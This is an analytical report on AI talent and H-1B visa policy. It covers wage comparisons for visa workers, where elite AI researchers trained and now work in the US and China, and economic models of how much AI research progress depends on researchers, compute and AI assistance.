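Another approach identifies probable visa workers within the survey itself, which avoids comparing base salary with total earnings. Borjas finds that recent immigrants in typical H-1B occupations or industries earn 8.1% less than comparable Americans. The gap is 15% after one year in the country and 2% after six. *Worker Selection and Skilled Immigration Policy* (Hegarty and Mehra, 2026) finds that probable visa workers earn 2.8% more. Its sample includes Indian and Chinese noncitizens who may have arrived many years ago, so both results could be right if newcomers start on lower pay and catch up. Overall, the evidence suggests that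 the average gap is much smaller than 15%, but it doesn't establish whether visa workers earn slightly less or slightly more than Americans.

### What pay says about the worker a firm loses

Suppose a firm can hire an American for $125,000 or an equally capable visa candidate for $107,000. If it loses the lottery, it can hire the American for $18,000 more a year, which fits the crowd-out that Doran and colleagues find. If the visa candidate also costs $125,000, the firm has paid legal fees and risked losing the lottery without saving on salary. It presumably expects the candidate to offer something it can't easily find elsewhere, which would fit the results of Dimmock and colleagues for start-ups.

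However, a worker can be both scarce and underpaid. Borjas estimates that 9.4% of H-1B workers change jobs in a year, compared with 20% to 25% of similar graduates. Workers who can't easily leave have little power to demand a raise. If the candidate's work is worth $200,000 to the firm and $107,000 would keep them, losing the lottery costs the firm far more than the $18,000 saving on wages. Clemens argues that a pay gap between visa workers and Americans doesn't measure how far either group's pay falls below the value of what they produce.

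Borjas's own model allows for this. A firm prefers the visa worker if

π ≤ ln(American's wage) − ln(visa worker's wage)

where π is any extra cost of employing the visa worker, as a share of pay, and is negative if that worker is more productive. For 32% of the visa workers, Borjas estimates that a comparable American would have been cheaper. Firms hired them anyway, so π must have been negative. Predictions for individuals are rough, and the true share may be lower, but even the estimate most favorable to the cheap-labor view can't explain every hire by low pay.

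The gap also varies enormously between employers. The table converts Borjas's estimates to percentages, without the adjustments for time in the job or bonuses.

| Employer | New visa workers, 2021–2024 | Pay relative to comparable Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon.com Services | 13,301 | +19% |
| Meta | 3,944 | +13% |
| Google | 5,179 | +1% |
| Microsoft | 4,271 | −7% |
| Apple | 2,609 | −8% |
| Infosys | 10,198 | −16% |
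| Tata Consultancy Services | 7,938 | −19% |
| Wipro | 3,436 | −33% |
| All firms outside the largest 25 | 253,457 | −17% |

Cheap labor is a poor explanation for why Google and Meta, which both develop frontier models, hire H-1B workers. That explanation is much more plausible for the outsourcing companies.

Age matters too. He and Ozimek find that visa workers aged 22 and 23 earn over 20% more than Americans of the same age, and that visa workers start to earn less than their American peers only at around 34. Older visa workers are more likely to come from abroad and to work for outsourcing companies. New H-1B workers in AI, most of whom studied in the United States, probably resemble the younger group. They earn $150,000 on average, 37% more than H-1B workers in general, but none of these studies compares them with Americans who do the same AI work.

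### How selection by wage changes who comes

The weighted draw of 2026 favors candidates with better pay for their occupation and area. Hegarty and Mehra use an economic model to estimate what this does to the quality of visa workers. In the model, some workers are about three times as productive as others, and a firm sees only an imperfect signal of which kind it has met. It applies for a visa if

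V_L + p(V_H − V_L) ≥ c ÷ x

The firm expects to gain *V_L* from a less productive worker and *V_H* from a more productive one, and *p* is the probability that the candidate is the more productive kind. Applying costs *c*, and the chance of winning the lottery is *x*. If applying costs $8,000 and the chance of winning is 30%, the firm spends about $27,000 on applications for each successful hire. Firms therefore don't apply for the weakest candidates, though they still apply for some who have only a 3% chance of being highly productive.

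In the model, giving better-paid candidates more lottery tickets raises the average productivity of foreign hires by 4.65%. The skilled sector's output rises by only about 0.09%, because new visa workers are a small part of that sector. If firms raise some salaries just enough to reach the next wage level, the productivity gain falls to 2.42%. The model counts only what workers produce themselves. It leaves out inventions that other people build on, which are the main reason to think a few AI researchers could matter so much.

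It also assumes that a higher wage level always means a more productive worker. Under the real rule, a software developer in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, must earn $149,365 to reach Level I and $264,514 to reach Level IV. An AI engineer there on $180,000 gets one ticket in the lottery. Kraus points out that a mid-career event planner could have better odds than an early-career AI engineer. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the rule would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3%. A laboratory that offers a base salary of $300,000 would do well in the draw, but a start-up that pays largely in shares would not, because only guaranteed pay counts.

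The Economic Innovation Group proposes ranking candidates by wage, adjusted for age and local cost of living, and giving visas to the highest-ranked. In its simulation for fiscal 2024, this raises the number of AI workers from 1,043 to 3,330, or 3.9% of new recipients, and their average salary from $150,000 to $169,000. The group treats the lottery winners as a sample of everyone who entered, because the government chose them at random. It draws from them repeatedly to rebuild the full pool of entries, ranks that pool by wage, and averages the results of 200 runs.

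Many people were registered more than once that year, which distorts the result because the rebuilt pool represents registrations, not people. The simulation also assumes that employers would enter the same candidates at the same salaries under the new rule, although Hegarty and Mehra's result shows how much firms could gain by adjusting pay. The direction of the result is convincing because AI workers earn more than most visa workers, but the tripling is only a rough estimate.

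Ranking by wage would also change the results of a study of visa workers. If an AI worker has ten times the effect of any other visa worker, raising the AI share from 1.1% to 3.9% would increase the average effect per visa by about 23%, even if no individual worker became more productive.

### Immigrant founders of AI companies

The National Foundation for American Policy finds that 28 of 43 top American AI companies, or 65%, have at least one immigrant founder, and that 18 have a founder who came as an international student. Kraus reports a similar share, 60%, for the American companies on the 2025 Forbes list of 50 promising AI start-ups, and says the pattern also held in 2019 and 2023.

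Kraus compares this with the immigrant share of the US population, about 14%, but the company figure includes any company with at least one immigrant founder. If companies had three founders each and 30% of all founders were immigrants, 66% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder (1 − 0.7³). The population is also the wrong benchmark for a field in which 70% of full-time graduate students at American universities come from abroad, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Immigrants might start AI companies no more often than Americans with the same training.

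Even a correct comparison wouldn't show what would have happened without these founders, because a list of successful companies can't distinguish between several cases. Some of their co-founders might have started the same company with someone else. Where several teams were pursuing the same idea, an American competitor might have taken the market. Other founders might have built their companies in London or Toronto, which would have been a loss to the United States but not to the world. And in some cases nobody else had the necessary skill or idea, so the company wouldn't exist anywhere.

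The figures also don't show what the H-1B contributed. Ten of the 28 companies have no founder who came as a student, and their immigrant founders may have arrived as children, as relatives of residents or on other work visas. An H-1B also ties its holder to an employer, which makes it an awkward visa for starting a company. A better test would follow foreign graduates in AI who entered the H-1B lottery and compare how many winners and losers later founded companies, and in which country. But founders of leading companies are so rare that even a large lottery might include only a handful.

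## Where leading AI researchers train and work

Visa records leave out many leading AI researchers, including those who never leave their own country. Analysts find out where these researchers train and work by tracing conference authors, collecting career profiles, or looking up the people who worked on a particular AI model. The results can seem contradictory. By 2025 more elite AI researchers worked in China than in the United States, yet of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there.

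### Conference authors in 2022 and 2025

The most quoted figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its China center. They studied researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine learning conferences, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of them, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of an article by Ma. They count the country of a person's first degree as that person's origin.

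The table compares these authors with those of the 2022 conference. The exact workplace shares are from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

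The number of researchers working in the United States may have grown even as the country's share fell. NeurIPS accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors also doubled, the number working in the United States rose by nearly half (2 × 34.2 ÷ 46.4 = 1.47), while the number working in China tripled.

China's share can grow because more researchers start out there or because more of them stay:

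share working in China ≈ share with a Chinese first degree × share of those who work in China

This gives 26% for 2022 (0.46 × 0.57) and 39% for 2025 (0.57 × 0.69). If Chinese graduates had been no more likely to stay in 2025 than in 2022, the 2025 figure would be 32%. So about half of China's gain came from educating a larger share of the world's elite researchers, and about half from keeping a larger share of those it educated. American visa policy could have a large effect on how many of them stay in China, but hardly any on how many China educates.

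With a sample this large, chance could move the shares by only about one percentage point. Gaps in the data are a bigger concern. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers describe their own careers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang used people with full histories, so the shares will be off if Chinese and American authors complete their profiles at different rates.

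The starting point is also uncertain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites an earlier edition of the same project, which put the US share in 2022 at 42% and China's at 28%. On those numbers, the US share has fallen by 8 points instead of 12. China still has the larger share in 2025.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio compares

Ma and Yang also report that the "balance of talent flows" between the United States and China was 30 to 1 in 2025, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment page explains the 2022 figure as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, so the ratio compares people who were present, regardless of when they moved. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the ratio in much the same way.

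The ratio depends on very few people. About 1,830 of the sampled researchers with a Chinese first degree worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would imply only about 60 American-educated researchers in China, and some of those are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in America. The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, so the fall from 46 to 30 could be due to a few people.

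The report gives the United States a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the number of sampled people who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they reflect moves over whole careers rather than in one year. For China, roughly 1,830 people had gone abroad and about 100 had come in. By the same arithmetic, about 65% of the sampled researchers in the United States had taken their first degree in another country.

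### Researchers who stay and researchers who arrive

An earlier study of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 people who had taken their first degree in China and were doing research in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed these 100 people and found that six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. That is a loss of a little over 2% a year. Allowing for chance, the true share that stayed is probably between 79% and 92%.

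Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or postdoctoral work. The ten who went to China include two start-up founders and two leaders at large technology companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. If a few people matter far more than the rest, losing ten in 100 could be more serious than it looks.

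This study can't show whether the United States still attracts Chinese researchers, because it includes only people who had already come. Counting new arrivals would show a decline sooner, since a fall in arrivals changes the total number of researchers slowly. Suppose a country has 1,000 foreign researchers, and each year 100 arrive and 25 leave. If arrivals then fall by 80%, to 20, the country still has 995 foreign researchers a year later. After ten years it has 950, when it would otherwise have had 1,750.

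The best-known figure on arrivals is from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. According to its summary, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The data come from the company Zeki, which identifies people from public AI work such as papers, datasets and new models.

The chapter, however, defines mobility as net flow, the number of people who move in minus the number who move out. The US figure, a 12-month rolling average, peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% fall refers to this measure, the 2017 figure was about 236. If 100 people had left in each period, arrivals would have fallen from 336 to 126, a little over 60%. With more departures, the percentage fall would be smaller. Stanford HAI repeats the claim about people "moving to the United States"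 on its website, above a chart of net flows.

Zeki's data also leave out people in China, where most of the elite researchers in the Carnegie sample began, so they probably miss many moves between Beijing and San Francisco. The chapter's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country has the same limitation. The recent numbers may also be too low, because someone who moved in late 2025 may not yet have published anything from a new address.

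The net flow is small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki counts as already in the United States. If 26.0 is a monthly average, the country gained about 310 people in 2025. Net flow also fell to slightly below zero in Canada and Germany, while India's losses shrank. This could mean that AI researchers are moving less everywhere, not just avoiding the United States.

### The authors of DeepSeek's models

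In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution updated a study of the people who wrote papers on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The updated study covers seven papers and 356 authors. Johnston and Zegart found past affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among all 356, the share would be 41% if none of the other 85 fit that description and 65% if all of them did.

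Eighty DeepSeek authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them now work in China. The 2025 edition of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, reports that 63% of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States, and that 70.3% of all internationally mobile authors ended up in China.

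Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so researchers who had returned to China were far more likely to be in their sample than researchers who had stayed abroad. Their results therefore don't show that 70% of all Chinese researchers who go abroad come back. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and found that few left. The two findings can both be right. If 1,000 Chinese researchers come to the United States and 100 go home to work for DeepSeek, 90% have stayed, but a study of DeepSeek would include only the 100 who went home.

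More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers never left China, including ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers. This shows that a company can build models near the frontier with a team trained mostly at home. But authors who had been abroad may have brought back methods that the whole team used, so the study can't show how well DeepSeek would have done without them.

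The author lists also have problems. Zegart and Johnston noted in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek* that DeepSeek changed how it categorized contributors between papers. The data for that report came from OpenAlex, a database of publications, which would probably miss a US internship or master's degree that led to no paper. Citations are a poor guide to how good these researchers were when DeepSeek hired them. The median citation count for the whole group rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because many researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers.

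### Why the counts diverge

Estimates of the size of the field can differ more than tenfold depending on how it is defined. Zeki's count for the United States is 220,520, while the research-data company Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, 凤凰网 reports. By Digital Science's count, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

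Estimates can differ even for the same conference. *The Economist* found that 51% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started out in China, while Ma and Yang report 57%. The six-point gap is too large to be chance in samples of this size, so the two analyses must differ in how authors were selected or classified.

| Source | People counted | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS authors with full career histories | Researchers whose employers don't publish |
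| Sheehan and Zhuang | Chinese researchers in the United States in 2019 | Those who never came, or came later |
| Stanford HAI | People outside China with public AI work | Everyone in China |
| Hoover Institution | Authors of DeepSeek's papers | Chinese researchers who work elsewhere |

The first row is the most worrying for a forecast of frontier AI. Companies produced about 92% of the notable AI models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and the developers of the most capable models now disclose the least about them. Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST lead the Carnegie ranking, which Google led in 2022. Google may have fallen in the ranking because its researchers publish less, rather than because it has fewer of them. If American laboratories have cut back on publishing more than Chinese ones, the US share of conference authors would fall even if no researchers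 moved.

The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, almost the reverse of their positions among NeurIPS authors. According to *The Economist*'s analysis, only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. But a leaked list of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Lab suggested that half came from China. The two groups are hard to compare because a long list of contributors includes engineers and support staff, while a small founding team consists of the people a company has competed hardest to hire.

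### Doctoral programs as the way in

Most of the Chinese and Indian researchers at leading American companies did not come to the United States as employees. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) covers 1,757 people who completed AI dissertations at 20 top-ranked American universities between 2014 and 2018. Just over half had earned their first degree abroad, including 20% in China and 8% in India. More than 90% of every group stayed in the United States after graduating.

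An American doctorate makes it easier for foreign researchers to get permission to work in the United States, because student visas have no cap and graduates can start work before they win the H-1B lottery. Fry and Glennon argue that it also solves an information problem. American companies struggle to judge graduates of unfamiliar universities in Wuhan or Chennai, and those graduates have few contacts at the companies.

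Professors from the same countries as foreign applicants help them gain admission, since they know the applicants' universities and often the applicants themselves. Foreign students were 13 to 15 percentage points more likely than American classmates to have an immigrant adviser, after adjusting for earlier publications, program and other differences. In a survey, 60% of foreign students and 45% of American students had known their adviser before they started.

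Advisers and internships then lead to jobs. Fry and Glennon look separately at students from lower- and middle-income Asian countries, 96% of whom came from China or India. These students were about 22 percentage points more likely than Americans to intern in industry, and 27% of those surveyed said their adviser had arranged an internship, compared with 5% of Americans. The table shows where graduates went first.

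| First degree | First job in industry | First job at a leading AI employer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 26% |
| China, India and similar Asian countries | 70% | 51% |
| Other countries | 58% | 38% |

These associations may not be causal. Students who already wanted to work in industry may have looked for advisers with industry contacts, and more Asian students said they had such plans from the start. Only 14% of the graduates answered the survey, and the "leading AI employers" include Disney and Wells Fargo. The graduates also finished before the current AI boom. But the survey helps check studies that infer origin from a first degree. That method correctly identified 98% of the Americans and 81% of the immigrants, so such studies tend to undercount immigrants.

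Fry and Glennon conclude that the supply of researchers is vulnerable at several points before the H-1B lottery. A cut in student visas would reduce the supply years before companies noticed a shortage of candidates. Losing foreign-born professors could also reduce it, even if visas stayed available. One person they interviewed now warns Indian applicants against coming to America if they hope to stay after graduating.

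### How much American policy contributed

Policies aimed at students and scientists from China are more likely to explain the Carnegie figures than changes to the H-1B program. From 2018, the US government restricted some Chinese students' visas, and many faced long delays. In 2020, President Trump suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers, a measure that Ma wants the government to repeal. Neither the $100,000 fee nor the weighted lottery explains the figures. Authors submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May of that year, four months before the fee took effect, and the H-1B cap was the same in 2022 and 2025.

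The Justice Department also ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, and many of the cases collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

The timing is consistent with these policies having an effect, at least before 2022. The share of researchers with a Chinese first degree who were studying or working in China rose from 37% in the 2019 sample to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The larger increase came during the China Initiative, but the pandemic also closed borders in those years, and Chinese AI companies were growing throughout the period.

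*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest causal estimate of where people went. It uses career histories to compare ethnically Chinese graduate students with others before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral program, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards.

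The students whom America lost became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. If better opportunities in China were the main reason for this pattern, they should have gone home instead. This is fairly good evidence that conditions in the United States drove some of them away, though the data cover science and engineering as a whole and end before the AI boom.

Other studies measure how the tension affected research. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 113,000 scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion and colleagues, 2023) finds that after the China Initiative began, the average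 quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. Because these policies hurt research in both countries, they did not necessarily change which one leads.

The mobility estimates give a rough idea of how much of China's gain among conference authors policy could explain. Together, a 16% fall in attendance and a 4% fall in staying reduce the number of Chinese graduates with American careers by about 19% (1 − 0.84 × 0.96). Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who worked abroad fell by 28%, from 43% to 31%. A second shock as large as the first would therefore explain at most two-thirds of that drop. Since the drop accounts for only half of China's gain, the shock would explain about a third of the gain, and less if some of the students went to Britain or Canada instead of staying home.

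That calculation uses an estimate from an earlier period, so the effect after 2022 could be larger or smaller. But American policy probably accounts for well under half of the change.

### Jobs and recruitment visas in China

The largest cause is probably the growth of Chinese education. Fry and Glennon note that China admitted about 1 million college students in 1998 and more than 9 million in 2020. For years the country had too few research jobs for the most ambitious of them, which was one reason they went abroad.

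Ten years ago, China had few places to work at the forefront of AI. Now, Sheehan and Zhuang point out, a researcher can train frontier models there without moving across the world or working in a second language. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes the Chinese industry as "formidable" and names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies have also been giving employees shares to retain them.

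None of these sources estimates how many people stayed for such reasons. South Korea keeps 77% of its elite researchers, a higher share than China does, although the United States has no comparable measures against Korean students. This hints that home employers can be enough to keep researchers. The share of Indian researchers who work in the United States has also fallen, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but India has no AI industry on the scale of China's to draw them home, which suggests that home employers are not the whole explanation.

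China's efforts to recruit foreigners have contributed little to its lead so far. Over the past two years it has offered generous research grants and introduced a visa for scientists, The Straits Times reports. The K visa, available since October 2025, lets young foreign graduates in science and technology come without a sponsoring employer, but it arrived too late to affect who wrote the 2025 NeurIPS papers. Of the roughly 4,170 researchers in China in the Carnegie sample, only about 100 took their first degree elsewhere. If the visa works, that number should grow in later editions.

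The 2020 suspension could test American policy better than any of these comparisons. It applies only to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Researchers could compare AI graduates of the affected universities with graduates of similar universities not covered by the rule, before and after 2020. Both groups could take the same jobs at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, so any gap that opened between them would be due to the visa rule. The main obstacle is that the US government has not published a list of the institutions, so researchers would have to infer it from visa refusals.

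## How much AI progress depends on researchers

China's growing share of elite researchers will help it lead in frontier AI only to the extent that progress depends on researchers. People in the field disagree about how much it does. Some think leadership depends on a few exceptional researchers, and some think it depends on computing power. Others think AI systems now do so much of the research that the number of people matters less each year.

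The argument that AI progress depends on exceptional researchers is that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, and few people can have them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Judgment also matters, because a laboratory wastes fewer experiments when its people are good at choosing problems and noticing dead ends.

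In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that much of AI progress depends on computing power. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, changed the field, but they arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic argues that progress during these periods is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon it gets the results.

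Anthropic also argues that AI is taking over the research. Writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time. People still choose goals and judge results, but AI may learn to do that too.

### A production function for AI research

Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function. For AI research, the output *R* is improvement in algorithms, the methods used to build a model. The main inputs are research labor *L* and the computing power *K* that runs the experiments. The simplest version is

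R = K^(1 − a) × L^a

Here *a* is the labor elasticity, so 1% more labor raises output by about *a* percent. The elasticity of computing is 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0.5 and a laboratory loses 10% of its researchers, its output falls by about 5%, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

How easily one input can replace the other also matters. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company will raise its computing per researcher by σ percent. The simple formula assumes that σ is 1. A more general one allows any value:

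R = [(1 − a)K^ρ + aL^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by designing better experiments. When it is close to zero, every idea needs its own test that uses a lot of computing, so extra researchers wait for a turn on the computers. The table shows how research output changes when *a* is 0.5, computing stays fixed, and the laboratory starts with the two inputs in balance.

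| Elasticity of substitution | 10% fewer researchers | Half as many researchers | Ten times as much labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement possible) | −10% | −50% | No change |
| 0.1 | −6% | −46% | +8% |
| 1 | −5% | −29% | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | −5% | −27% | 4.6 times |
| Unlimited | −5% | −25% | 5.5 times |

The effect of a small loss of researchers depends little on how easily they can be replaced (σ), unless σ is close to zero. Even then, a laboratory that already had more researchers than its computers could support would lose nothing at first. But for a tenfold increase in labor, which AI systems might provide, the result ranges from no gain to more than a fivefold gain, depending on σ.

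These formulas treat all researchers as equal, which people who believe that some researchers are exceptional would reject. Suppose instead that a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, ten of whom each contribute as much as 100 of the others. With the simple formula and *a* at 0.5, losing 100 ordinary researchers would cut output by 2.5%, while losing the ten would cut it by 29%. A visa lottery that turned researchers away at random would usually do little harm to such a laboratory, but it would occasionally do a great deal.

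### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate

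ln(K ÷ L) = σ ln(w ÷ r) + company

where *w* is the average wage, *r* is the price of computing, and the company term removes lasting differences between companies. The result is 2.58, with a 95% range of about 1.3 to 3.9 based on the larger of their two standard errors. On this estimate, computing and researchers replace each other easily.

However, an experiment on a small model may not show what will work in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their economic model, but the range runs from about −0.9 to 0.7, so the true value could be zero or somewhat above it.

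The two versions give very different results if a laboratory hires 10% more researchers but buys no more computers. If σ is 2.58 and *a* is 0.5, its research output rises by about 5%. If σ is zero, its output doesn't rise. The same applies to adding AI agents. In the version with large experiments, even a laboratory with a million agents would still have to wait for its test results.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, in every year. The number of large experiments a company could run is then the same throughout the data, so one of the two inputs they want to compare does not vary. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

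The higher estimate also depends on how computing is priced and which years are included. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. In their model, a value below 1 means that a shortage of computing eventually limits what more labor can achieve, yet they describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. When they use only the years from 2020, the estimate is 1.49, with a range that extends well below 1. They also include sales and office staff in their headcounts and treat all workers as equally able, so they can't test whether a few workers matter most.

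### The elasticity of labor

Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily computing replaces labor but don't report the labor elasticity. Most estimates of it are informed guesses. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labor an elasticity of 0.55 and computing 0.45. With this formula, losing 10% of researchers would reduce progress in algorithms by 5.6%. Tadepalli offers the formula as one way to model research and argues that the post's main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

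Anthropic thinks that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a roughly 40-fold gain in staff productivity, about ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If the elasticity is constant, these figures imply two more values for it, 0.19 (since 40^0.19 ≈ 2) and 0.43 (since 5^0.43 ≈ 2). A 10% loss of labor would then slow progress by 2% or 4.4%.

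Losing 10% of researchers probably slows progress less than having everyone work 10% more slowly, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and a smaller team duplicates less. The elasticity with respect to headcount is therefore likely to be lower than those values.

Company accounts could replace these guesses. If doubling both researchers and computing doubles research output, and a company divides its budget to get the most research, the labor elasticity equals labor's share of research spending. For example, a hypothetical laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing for experiments would have a labor elasticity of 0.25. Losing 10% of its researchers would reduce its output by about 2.6%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this division of spending among the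 most important figures that AI companies could publish.

### How fast algorithms improve

Economists can also measure the output of research directly. Algorithmic progress means that a model of a given ability takes less computing to train. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then separated the effect of computing from that of better methods with the equation

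C = k ln(F) + b

*C* is a model's capability, *F* the computing used to train it, and *b* the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the methods were the same and only the computing differed. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

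The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The estimate is a fourfold improvement each year using one generation of Llama and twentyfold using another. Across all three generations, Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Their central estimates are that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year and that better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3, a little more than half as much.

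Progress looks slower for small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which is about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the difference may be that some methods help much only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a small model and four times as efficient for a model trained with 100,000 times the computing. A brilliant researcher with few computers might discard such a method because the gain would look too small.

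Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms more credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that they have been the main source of recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. If outsiders have also increasingly overestimated the computing used to train other models, the sixfold figure is too low, because Ho and colleagues' method attributes some gains from algorithms to computing.

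*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, that were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, rose from 130 to 140.5. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes.

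Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because better algorithms reduce the computing that a model of given ability needs, but laboratories use a lot of computing to find those algorithms. A laboratory needs some computing to train the final model and more to run experiments, generate training data and develop reinforcement learning. In the production function, algorithmic progress is the output and researchers are only one of the inputs, so evidence that algorithms drive AI progress does not show that researchers alone drive it.

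### How much of the research AI already does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, criticized the company for relying on an earlier staff survey. It objected to the survey's size and framing, and said that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

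Tests with a fixed goal are more convincing. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code run about three times as fast, and in April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher was making a mistake and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose only moments of this kind, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment in general.

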